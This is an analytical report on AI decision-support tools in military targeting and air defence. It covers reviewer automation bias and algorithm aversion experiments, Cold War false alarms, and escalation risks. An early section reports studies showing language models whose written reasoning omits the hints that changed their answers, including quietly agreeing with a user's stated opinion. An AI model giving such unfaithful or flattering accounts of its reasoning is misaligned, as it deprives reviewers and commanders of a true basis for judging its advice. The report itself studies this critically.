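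In war, finding out which recommendations were right may be the hardest part. Annett and Giordano warn that commanders often learn about the effects of their actions through the same data systems that informed the decision. A drone image can confirm that a building burned, but not that it contained a launcher. Unless someone checks by other means, the headquarters may never learn that the true count was 140.

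### How far written reasons match the real ones

Many LLMs now produce a chain of thought, a series of steps written before the answer. Researchers call it faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer. To test this, they ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint added. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, in a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of cases for the worst model and 89.9 per cent for the best. Young set out to extend earlier research by Chen and colleagues, which had found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

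The type of hint also made a difference. When the hint played on the models' tendency to agree with the user, the models acknowledged it in their reasoning in 53.9 per cent of cases. Suppose a colonel writes, "I think the launcher is at the northern site, please assess." If the model in the headquarters behaves like those in the test, it may name the northern site and give a tidy argument that does not mention the colonel's opinion. The colonel could then mistake the answer for independent confirmation.

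Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working text but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. An interface that shows only the final answer therefore hides the working text, which is more informative.

These percentages are inexact, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes what the test measures, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems right in some cases, since an explanation can be incomplete without being false. An officer who recommends the nearest battery because it is nearest might not mention that the colonel also favours it.

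The difficulty of the task may also matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. The reasoning behind a complicated plan could therefore be more informative than the reasoning behind a quiz answer. But the paper also cites evidence that models can keep producing reasoning long after their answer is fixed. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes "silent error corrections", in which a model reaches the right result but the mistake stays in the written steps.

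For a military reviewer, the written reasons are still worth reading for factual errors, but they cannot show that nothing else influenced the recommendation.

### What the remedies can do

Explanation tools for image recognisers typically mark the parts of a picture that most affected the label. This can expose a crude error, such as a "launcher" label that depends on the trees around a vehicle. But *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) points out that a system with explanations can be as opaque in use as one without them, and that a misleading explanation may damage trust more than having no explanation. Whether explanations improve a reviewer's decisions is a separate question, which researchers have tested with Israeli personnel.

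A displayed confidence figure is only as reliable as its calibration, and it can anchor the reviewer's own estimate. Talbert proposes that the software show its recommendation first and reveal the confidence figure only after the analyst has recorded a judgement. This takes time, and Talbert accepts that such safeguards may have to give way to speed in missile defence, where seconds matter.

Commanders can also ignore warnings they do see. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, relaying a CNN report from July 2026, describes warnings in the Pentagon's targeting systems that some Iranian target records were outdated. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, and two said this contributed directly to the strike on the Minab school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the account. If the account is true,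 opacity was only part of the problem at Minab, and a clearer display might not have prevented the strike.

Keeping rejected alternatives visible is the most direct answer to the triage trap. In the invented air-defence headquarters, a grey line reading "fighter unavailable, status one hour old" would have been enough to prompt a phone call. Talbert adds that questioning a target should be as easy as approving it, because approval becomes the default if it takes one click and a challenge takes five. However, software can only list alternatives that it generated.

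Logs help mainly after the event. A useful log would record the input data, the model version, the thresholds, the options that the software dropped and what the reviewer saw. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require logs and faithful, human-readable reasoning traces from the systems it buys. Requiring logs is practical now, but a requirement for faithful traces is harder to enforce while researchers get such different results from the same cases, and a log will store misleading traces along with accurate ones. CSET also proposes that an officer in each unit record flaws and user mistakes, as the services already do for accidents.

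Independent testing can reveal most about performance if the test conditions resemble those of actual use. Before the tool with the 97 per cent result received the briefing package, its developers standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative text. A night shift with five minutes would have to use unprepared data. In an earlier Air Force experiment, software produced 1.25 courses of action a second, while human teams took 5.3 minutes for each one. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that not all the software's plans were viable and that the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather. A hurried reviewer is likely to miss such errors.

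A small test can catch serious overconfidence. If recommendations labelled 90 per cent confident were right 90 per cent of the time, a random sample of 20 would contain 14 or fewer correct ones only about once in 90 tries. A unit that got this result would have good reason to stop trusting the label. But the sample has to come from current operations, which is why CSET recommends regular recertification.

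*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) worked through a hypothetical targeting program under the Pentagon's software acquisition rules and found no fixed mechanism to verify that meaningful human oversight was technically possible before the program entered its execution phase. The safest course may be to limit what the software does. Cropsey, an Air Force official, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in narrow uses, operators still have a fairly good sense of what the result should look like.

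### Are human staffs any less opaque?

Wood answers the complaint that AI is opaque by arguing that humans are opaque too. Commanders trust intelligence officers every day without being able to see inside their heads. In Wood's view, trust has never required transparency. It comes from performance under test and from familiarity, as it does between a handler and a working dog.

This is a good answer to the demand that software reveal its inner workings before a commander may use it. Some software is easier to examine than a person. Engineers can run it on thousands of recorded cases, or repeat one case with a single fact changed. For example, they can add a flight plan and see whether the software still reports a "probable cruise missile". An LLM may need several runs of each version because its answers can vary. Repeating a case is harder with a human officer, who would remember the first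 attempt. The software should also be compared with people working under wartime stress, not with an ideal staff. In the later planning experiment, the Air Force deliberately put its human planners under stress, as war would, and the algorithms were unaffected.

The comparison is weaker when something looks wrong. A staff officer can look into a query, as with the missing fighter, and may notice something that nobody thought to put in the database. Wood and Rebera argue that people deciding whether to attack a lawful target can see reasons to hold back that no designer could list in advance. An LLM will also answer follow-up questions, but given Young's results, a commander shouldn't assume that the answer describes how it reached its first recommendation. The officer is also answerable for bad advice. And if 20 headquarters use the same model, they may all make the same mistake at the same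 time, whereas 20 officers would probably make different ones.

Retraining weakens Wood's argument from familiarity. A handler learns a dog's habits over months, but an update can change a model's behavior overnight without changing the interface. For reviewers to develop the trust Wood describes, an armed force would have to keep each version in service long enough for them to learn how it behaves, and tell them when the version changes.

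## How people judge AI recommendations under pressure

At the 1,000 recommendations an hour claimed for Maven, each of 20 reviewers would have 72 seconds per recommendation. What they add in that time depends on how many of the software's mistakes they catch. If N is the number of recommendations, a the share that are correct and d the share of the wrong ones that reviewers catch, then

errors passed = N(1 − a)(1 − d)

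With N = 1,000, a = 0.9 and d = 0.6, the software makes 100 errors, of which the reviewers catch 60 and miss 40. These values are illustrative, since the Pentagon has published neither a nor d for Maven. Changes in a and d can also affect each other, which the next table illustrates, again with invented values for d.

| Situation | a | d | Errors passed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.90 | 0.60 | 40 |
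| Better software, less attentive reviewers | 0.98 | 0.20 | 16 |
| The same reviewers when the software fails in new conditions | 0.25 | 0.20 | 600 |

Reviewers may well become less attentive as software improves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people followed more wrong advice when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the second row, fewer errors pass than before despite this inattention, and even reviewers who caught nothing would let through only 20. Inattention becomes a problem in the third row, where accuracy drops to the level of the Air Force recogniser on its unfamiliar sensor. Reviewers would probably notice a failure on that scale before long, but 1,000 recommendations take only an hour, so many errors could pass first.

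Reviewers also reject good advice. If they rejected 20 per cent of the 900 correct recommendations in the first row, they would lose 180 of them. They would approve 760 recommendations in all, and 40 of those, about 5 per cent, would be wrong, compared with 10 per cent without review. Whether the lower error rate justifies losing 180 correct recommendations depends on what the force uses them for. Wrongly rejecting a supply route does much less harm than wrongly rejecting a recommendation to intercept a missile.

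The value of d falls when reviewers are less alert and when they can check a target only against the same outdated database that the software used. The formula does not count the options lost to the triage trap.

### Trusting too much and trusting too little

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. Reviewers make errors of commission when they act on wrong advice, for example by firing at an airliner because the screen labels it a missile, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no alert.

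In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues give two common explanations for over-reliance on AI recommendations. People save mental effort where they can, and accepting a ready-made answer saves a lot of it. They may also find it easier to live with a bad outcome if they can share the blame with a machine, which psychologists call moral buffering.

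Algorithm aversion may arise because people have relied on their own eyes all their lives and prefer them even to a tool they believe is accurate. People also often lose faith in software after seeing it make a mistake. Concern about blame can also lead an officer to reject a recommendation to strike. Refusing a strike usually means choosing inaction, and Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action.

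A single decision cannot show that a person is biased for or against AI advice, because someone who rejects a correct recommendation may have had good reason to doubt it. To demonstrate bias, a researcher has to know how accurate the advice is and show that people rely on it more or less than that accuracy justifies. Most of the military experiments do only part of this.

### Cadets and the wrong aircraft

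Horowitz and Kahn's 2024 study provides the baseline. In 2022, they gave a short test to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had ten or seven seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy, based on its wing taper, wing tips and tail. Most then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

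People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was strongest among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check all three features, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public.

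Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.

So the cadets were about half as likely to follow bad advice. It is less clear that the public was biased. Cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, about the same as chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an extensively tested adviser. The gap in following bad advice remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The effect also had little to do with machines, because neither group switched answers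 significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas the young members of the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. This is the most encouraging result in the study because it suggests that future officers will use information about a system's reliability if they receive it.

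The study's figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But they count people as following the advice only if they switched their answer to match it, so a cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer would be counted as rejecting the advice.

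The totals suggest that the researchers counted such cadets as averse. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easy rounds that should have come with AI advice. The advice was right in about half of these, or roughly 258, and the study records 229 rejections. Cadets who could identify most aircraft unaided are unlikely to have refused nearly nine out of ten correct suggestions. In most of the 229 cases, the cadet had probably just kept a right answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge what looks like a smaller problem, that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

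The comparison has other weaknesses. Only 236 of the 529 cadets contacted completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit. Chatbots became widely available in the three years between the two surveys. The cadets knew more about AI, but they also differ from other students in ways unrelated to their classes, so the study cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference. The study also did not test errors of omission.

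### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments in which a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel judged strikes using a replica of a real AI targeting system. This task is closer to approving an attack than identifying an aircraft in a quiz is.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study that Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The difference was especially large when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but it disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against making too much of one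 study.

This result seriously challenges the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. It is also hard to reconcile with the reports of 20-second approvals of Lavender's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later *Washington Post* reporting, think those early reports were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. The experiment cannot settle that dispute, because people who know they are being studied may take more care than they would on a long shift in wartime.

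Approval rates also do not measure accuracy. Suppose personnel approved 60 per cent of strikes proposed by officers and 50 per cent of those proposed by an AI. The lower rate for the AI would be algorithm aversion only if its information was at least as good as the officers', because if it was worse, personnel were right to be more careful.

The same caution applies to the explanations. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), explanatory features reduced aversion and promoted more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. But if an explanation makes people equally more likely to approve good strikes and bad ones, commanders will feel better about the system and d will not rise. A stronger test would include persuasive explanations for wrong targets and count how many of those targets the reviewers caught. Such explanations are a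 realistic danger because language models' written reasons often omit what actually influenced their output.

According to a reader's summary in the comments under Schneier's post, approval rates were higher among men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary. This detail comes only from that summary, so it needs checking. If it is correct, the choice of reviewer could matter as much as the design of the screen.

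Senior officers also seem to set conditions on their trust in AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate hypothetical systems with varying features to show how each feature affects the ratings. The officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions when it had a non-lethal purpose, high precision and some human control. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success, and international oversight increased their trust.

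These answers don't suggest blind deference to machines, but they come from a survey, and an officer can sincerely value human control and still approve 50 recommendations an hour without looking closely at any of them. Lushenko notes that military leaders set norms for their subordinates and that social pressure can affect whether people adopt AI. A captain whose general is enthusiastic about a new system may use it more than the captain's own trust would suggest.

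### When reviewers can see for themselves

Australian researchers found that AI labels made no significant difference when trainee officers had to decide whether to shoot (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). The 81 trainees each played a gunner operating a remote weapon to protect colleagues, and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. A stranger appeared, carrying a rifle or a camera in some clips and a gun or a phone in others, and the trainee had to shoot or hold fire. Software-style labels on the screen were correct, incorrect or absent.

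The first 54 trainees saw clear footage, and the labels had no effect on their decisions. The researchers wondered whether the footage was too easy to read, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees, but the labels still had no effect. With clear footage, 78.6 per cent of decisions were right when the labels were correct and 75.9 per cent when they were wrong. With blurred footage, trainees did slightly better with wrong labels (72.2 per cent) than with correct ones (69.4 per cent), presumably by chance.

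Many trainees evidently mistook the oddly shaped camera for a weapon. Correct labels could have helped, but they did not significantly reduce these mistakes. In clear footage, the researchers' model puts the chance of a correct decision at 94 per cent for a soldier with a rifle, but at only 32 per cent if the same figure held the camera. At that rate, trainees would shoot about two out of three people holding a camera. This suggests that they were ready to shoot, although the paper infers from another set of figures that they hesitated to pull the trigger.

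Many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after they noticed its first error. Dobos and colleagues, writing about the same experiments, add that the briefing had warned participants that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them altogether. A sample of 81 people is also too small to rule out a moderate effect. In one set of blurred clips, removing a wrong label lowered the estimated chance of a correct decision from 87 to 70 per cent. Even this large change, in an implausible direction, was not statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller real effect.

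### The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

In March 2003 a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A British military inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The crew tried one independent check by sending a signal to the Tornado's identification equipment, but it did not reply, probably because of a fault.

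The crew's acceptance of a wrong classification is a poor example of automation bias, although it resembles one. A Defense Science Board review in 2005 found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an organisation instructs people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior decisions rather than the operator's psychology. The shootdown of the Navy F-18 is an even poorer example, because commanders had put the launchers on standby to allow a second look.

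The USS Vincennes is the usual example of the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress.

The US Navy's investigation found that the Aegis system had recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. One operator also reported a military code, probably from a different aircraft. The correct data were available, but no message on the screen identified the aircraft as an airliner, and someone still had to combine the altitude and the code. The crew therefore rejected correct machine data more than a machine's recommendation.

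The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and the crew of the Vincennes both expected an attack. The Patriot crew was defending against missiles in the first days of a war. A year before the Vincennes incident, Iraqi missiles had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, in the same waters and killed 37 sailors. People may accept machine output that fits what they fear and overlook output that doesn't. If so, the same crew could show automation bias at one time and algorithm aversion at another. Two disasters cannot prove this, but it explains both better than the idea that some crews trust machines and others don't.

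### Why the results conflict

| Case | Evidence apart from the machine's | Cost of wrongly holding back | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point test | The aircraft's shape, for a few seconds | None | Mostly kept their first answer |
| Israeli replica system | A description of the strike | A missed strike, on paper | Approved strikes less readily when the AI was the source |
| Australian simulation | Video of the person | Colleagues come under simulated fire | Relied on their own eyes |
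| Patriot and the Tornado | An identification check that got no reply | A missile hits friendly forces | Accepted the machine's classification |
| Vincennes | Unanswered radio warnings | An aircraft attacks the ship | Misread or overlooked correct data |

The task probably explains a good deal of the difference. The West Point and Australian participants could look at the aircraft or the person and form a view before seeing the machine's advice, or without it. A Patriot operator sees a symbol that the machine has drawn. Much of the work that armed forces want AI to do is like the Patriot operator's, because nobody can look at 150 data sources and see a launcher. The Australian result therefore applies better to a gunner with a camera than to a targeting officer with a ranked list.

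Which choice is cautious also depends on the job. In the Israeli experiments it was to refuse, since a wrong approval would kill civilians and a wrong refusal would usually mean a lost opportunity. In air defence, a wrong refusal can kill the people the crew is there to protect. People are probably careful in both settings when lives are at stake, but that care would make them distrust the machine in the experiments and obey it in air defence.

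The experiments also exposed people to far more errors than a system in service should make. About half of the advice in the West Point test was wrong, as were half of the labels in the Australian clips, so the Australian trainees had good reason to stop trusting the labels. If Lyell and Coiera are right, an officer who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row is more likely to miss an error in the next one. For this reason alone, the experiments probably understate automation bias with reliable systems.

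The studies also did little to reproduce time pressure or fatigue. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and several Australian participants complained that the clips were too slow to feel urgent. None of the participants had been awake all night. No experiment has tested whether trained reviewers still catch a mostly reliable system's rare errors in the last hour of an eight-hour shift, although many reviewers will have that job.

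Cadets who learn about the limits of AI in class are trained very differently from Patriot crews whose instructors taught them to trust the software. Both groups may have done roughly what their training prepared them to do.

The experiments are good evidence that people don't always defer to machines, but only weak evidence that a tired crew with a minute to decide would not defer to a system that is usually reliable.

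### Training and lighter workloads

If training pushed the Patriot crews towards trust, it can presumably teach others to doubt a system when they have reason to. The legal journal JUSTICE recommends simulations that teach commanders to recognise when a system is behaving abnormally, along with procedural safeguards and a culture of critical use. It says the Israeli military already does this. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that the Australian forces include AI-assisted scenarios in their courses. Neither source reports a measured effect on errors.

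Showing trainees the system's mistakes can make them distrust it too much. The Australian participants saw mistakes and then ignored the labels, including the correct ones. Trainees need to see errors at about the rate the system will make them, over enough cases to learn where it tends to fail. The researchers suggest setting the AI's reliability at 80 per cent in future experiments. For training, it would be better to use the system's actual reliability in each kind of terrain or weather, if the force knows it.

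A force could also measure d by planting a few known errors among the recommendations during exercises and counting how many the reviewers catch. It would need to ensure that no planted target could reach a real weapon. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto the X-ray screen. A unit that catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a d of about 0.6 under those conditions. If d falls to 0.3 after six hours on shift, the shifts may be too long.

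Good reviewers take time to train. Georgia Tech (2026) published a former naval intelligence officer's argument that the United States can use AI in war today only because of decades of investment and experience. An army that cuts analysts when it buys AI software will have fewer people able to check the software's output.

Limiting the workload acts on d more directly, but it helps only if unreviewed recommendations are held or lapse. Suppose, again for illustration, that a careful check takes six minutes and catches 90 per cent of errors. Twenty reviewers could then check 200 recommendations an hour. If 90 per cent of recommendations are correct, 20 of the 200 would be wrong, and the reviewers would miss two. But if the headquarters lets the other 800 through unchecked, 80 more errors pass, for a total of 82, compared with the 40 that got past a hurried check of all 1,000.

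The six-minute check gives up much of the speed for which the force bought the system. A headquarters can keep more of that speed by reserving the check for strikes that could kill civilians and reviewing supply routes only briefly. It still has to trust whatever sorts the recommendations into the two groups, and a strike on a school that the database lists as a barracks would get only the brief review.

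Shereshevsky offers another reason to accept the drawback. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. In his example, a human process might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. Even if every target were lawful and every reviewer perfect, the destruction could be far greater. He argues from theory, without measurements, and says it remains an open question whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without such software. If he is right, a daily limit on how many targets reviewers may approve might solve the problem, but better reviewers would not.

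Neither remedy helps much when a duty commander has two minutes to decide about a radar track. The attacker sets the workload in missile defence, and the crew cannot delay it. Practice with false alarms would help, and so would a second source of information that does not depend on the same radar. Beyond that, the useful decisions have to come before the alert, when commanders choose which kinds of object the battery may engage automatically, in which airspace, and what the crew should do when the identification check gets no reply.

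## How faster decisions can escalate a crisis

When commanders make decisions faster in a crisis, a mistake on one side could set off deliberate acts by the other before anyone has found out what happened. If a duty commander misjudges a radar track and acts on it, staff at the headquarters across the border will react to that action, using their own radar and software and with just as little time to decide.

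### How speed could widen a conflict

If the battery in the invented case fires and the object turns out to be the neighbouring state's patrol aircraft, the neighbour's staff must decide whether this was an error or the start of an attack. Software cannot shorten some of their checks, because a helicopter has to fly to the wreck and somebody has to answer the telephone. If commanders must give orders before the results come in, they have to rely on the first report. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor*, an essay from a Canadian peace group, warns of inadvertent escalation for this reason and cites research on a human tendency to act even when waiting would be better. The essay contains no measurements, but lost checking time is still the best-supported link between speed and escalation, because Cold War false alarms show that a few more minutes of checking can reveal a mistake.

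The neighbour may also fear striking second. If its staff believe that the next salvo will destroy their launchers, they have a reason to fire now, even if they would rather wait for the facts. This argument is mostly theoretical. The closest evidence comes from wargames by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, which *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes. Many players who could hack the other side's nuclear command system did so, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. An exposed command system can evidently tempt an opponent, but the games did not test whether faster software would have the same effect.

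Automated systems could also react to each other. Suppose one side's drone moves closer for a better picture, the other side's air defences switch on their targeting radar, and the drone's software treats the radar as an attack and strikes it. Both systems have followed their settings, and the exchange may be over before a supervisor notices. Writers often compare this with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. Share prices recovered, but losses from a military strike can be permanent. There is no well-documented case of two armed forces' systems interacting in this way, so the evidence consists of an analogy and a wargame.

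Finally, one side's attempt to show restraint may fail. If the neighbour orders its aircraft home, software that only classifies objects might record only that three military aircraft changed course. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) judges that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. This is an expert judgement, not a measurement. Leaders may also have no time to send a signal, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that shorter decision times undermine hotline calls. The American think tank CNAS (2021) adds that wars could become much harder to end if combat outpaces human control.

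### Where the saved time goes

Faster software can also give people more time to think. Suppose a headquarters has 90 minutes to decide how to answer an attack, and its staff need 60 minutes to prepare a plan. That leaves 30 minutes for checking what happened. If software cuts the planning to 10 minutes, the staff have 80 minutes for checking.

| Situation | Minutes until the decision | Planning | Left for checking |
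|---|---|---|---|
| Staff plan by hand | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Software plans, and nobody acts sooner | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Software plans, and both sides act sooner | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| The rival acts sooner, and staff still plan by hand | 30 | 60 | None: the plan is 30 minutes late |

The software saves 50 minutes, so the headquarters gains checking time as long as the window shrinks by less than that. If the window shrank to 40 minutes, the headquarters would have only as much checking time as it had without the software.

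The table also shows why both sides would buy the software. If the rival keeps to the old pace, the buyer has 80 minutes for checking instead of 30. If the rival speeds up, the buyer still has 20 minutes, whereas its plan would be late without the software. Buying is better in both cases, but if both sides buy and attack sooner, each has 20 minutes for checking, down from 30. A headquarters can decide how to use the time the software saves, but the total time available to it depends largely on how soon the rival attacks.

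The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine and the pace of the opening strikes on Iran suggest that armed forces want to use the time saved by AI for action. Annett (2026) argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that the speed and quality of decisions will be decisive in war. She grants that faster decisions can leave politicians fewer opportunities to intervene, and she values human approval for decisions that commit a country. This compromise is reasonable if commanders can recognise such decisions in advance, but they might not see that shooting down a neighbour's patrol aircraft is one until the neighbour responds.

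Commanders may hurry unnecessarily. Project Ploughshares quotes the researcher Zena Assaad on a "fabricated fear of falling behind". A force that overestimates its rival's speed will give itself less time to decide, and the rival may see this and actually speed up.

### What one alarm is worth

How much checking time matters depends on how far anyone should believe the first report. Suppose the chance of a real missile attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000. The warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of quiet nights. If p is the chance of attack before the alarm, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

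chance of attack after an alarm = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Over 10 million nights, there would be 100 attacks, 99 of which would set off the alarm, and about 10,000 false alarms. So when the alarm sounds, the chance of an attack is 99 in about 10,100, or roughly 1 per cent. An officer who knows only that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks could easily think the chance is 99 per cent.

A second warning system that is equally accurate and fully independent would detect 98 of those 99 attacks and wrongly confirm only 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. If it also sounds, the chance of an attack rises to 98 in 108, or about 91 per cent. But if the second alarm comes from the same faulty source, it repeats every false alarm and the chance of an attack does not rise.

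| What the staff see | Quiet times (1 in 100,000) | Crisis (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% | 50% |
| A second alarm from the same faulty source | 1% | 50% |
| A second alarm from an independent source | 91% | 99.9% |
| An independent source that sees nothing | 0.01% | 1% |

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of attack. The crisis column shows why a false alarm is more dangerous when relations are bad. The equipment has not changed, but even officers who reason perfectly should take the same alarm much more seriously in a crisis.

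In the bottom row, waiting for an independent source cuts the risk of a mistake about a hundredfold. However, a sensor that detects nothing is evidence against an attack only after it has had time to detect one. A ground radar that cannot yet detect missiles beyond the horizon would report nothing whether or not an attack was under way.

### The false warnings of 1979 and 1983

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, reported a Soviet missile attack. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, includes Robert Gates's account of the incident. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by telephone that 250 missiles were on their way. He knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and asked for confirmation. In the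 next call, he heard that the number was 2,200. One minute before he meant to ring Carter, he learned in a third call that the other warning systems were reporting no launches.

The second call sounded like confirmation but added no evidence, because its larger number came from the same source as the first. Software that simulated an attack had somehow entered NORAD's live display, which also fed screens at the bomber command and the Pentagon, so staff in three command centres saw the same error. Data from other sensors showed that the warning was false. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, this took six minutes.

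During a false alarm in November 1979, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip put twos in place of zeros in messages that gave the number of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Three days later, a White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), reported that the computers had produced almost identical information while NORAD was running them to find the fault. Some bomber crews started their engines again, even though this was a clear case of a repeat alarm from one faulty source.

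The Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, in a much worse political climate. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs how a new satellite, Cosmos 1382, probably mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds above a Montana missile base for rocket exhaust. As more clouds caught the light, the system reported five launches. All five reports came from the same satellite and had the same cause, so they did not corroborate each other, although they appeared to.

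Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, drawing on knowledge of American intentions that the satellite could not supply. Physics Today adds that he doubted the new satellites and that the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual, though it would not have detected real missiles until minutes later. The Soviet Union apparently responded by adding a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that one of the two would always be free of glare and a second alarm would be much stronger evidence of an attack.

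Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war by himself. Podvig, one of the three who reconstructed the incident, says in Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025) that nobody would have launched anything on that information. The alert moved up the chain of command automatically, and Soviet procedures required several confirmations and, ultimately, evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The American alarms also had more than one safeguard. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials could have been more nervous if the same errors had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis, and the table's second column supports him.

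AI had no part in these errors. Modern fusion software could have compared the sensors in seconds, and Brzezinski could have learned on the first call that only one source showed an attack. But the software could also have merged their readings into a single label, "missile attack, 99 per cent", and hidden that fact, which he needed to judge the warning.

### Wargames with human players

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame in which players commanded AI and autonomous systems. The players used different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, and the speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation. This directly supports the idea that machines could escalate a crisis further than their owners intend, though RAND calls the study exploratory. It shows that experienced people can escalate inadvertently in this way, but it had no comparison game at human speed, so it doesn't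 measure how much more likely speed makes such escalation.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a 2023 game in which 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, advised the fictional Green State as its nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, threatened an ally. The researchers randomly chose half the groups to receive an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities and, for comparison, told the others that these capabilities were unknown. Purple's moves followed a script that became steadily more violent, ending in conventional strikes on Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases.

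Knowing about the AI of their rival, Purple, made no significant difference to the players' first response, to which parts of Purple's command network they attacked, or to how they rated the risk of nuclear war. In the last round, however, players who didn't know about it chose a stronger conventional response, hoping to "escalate to de-escalate". Those who did know preferred limited strikes that left a way out.

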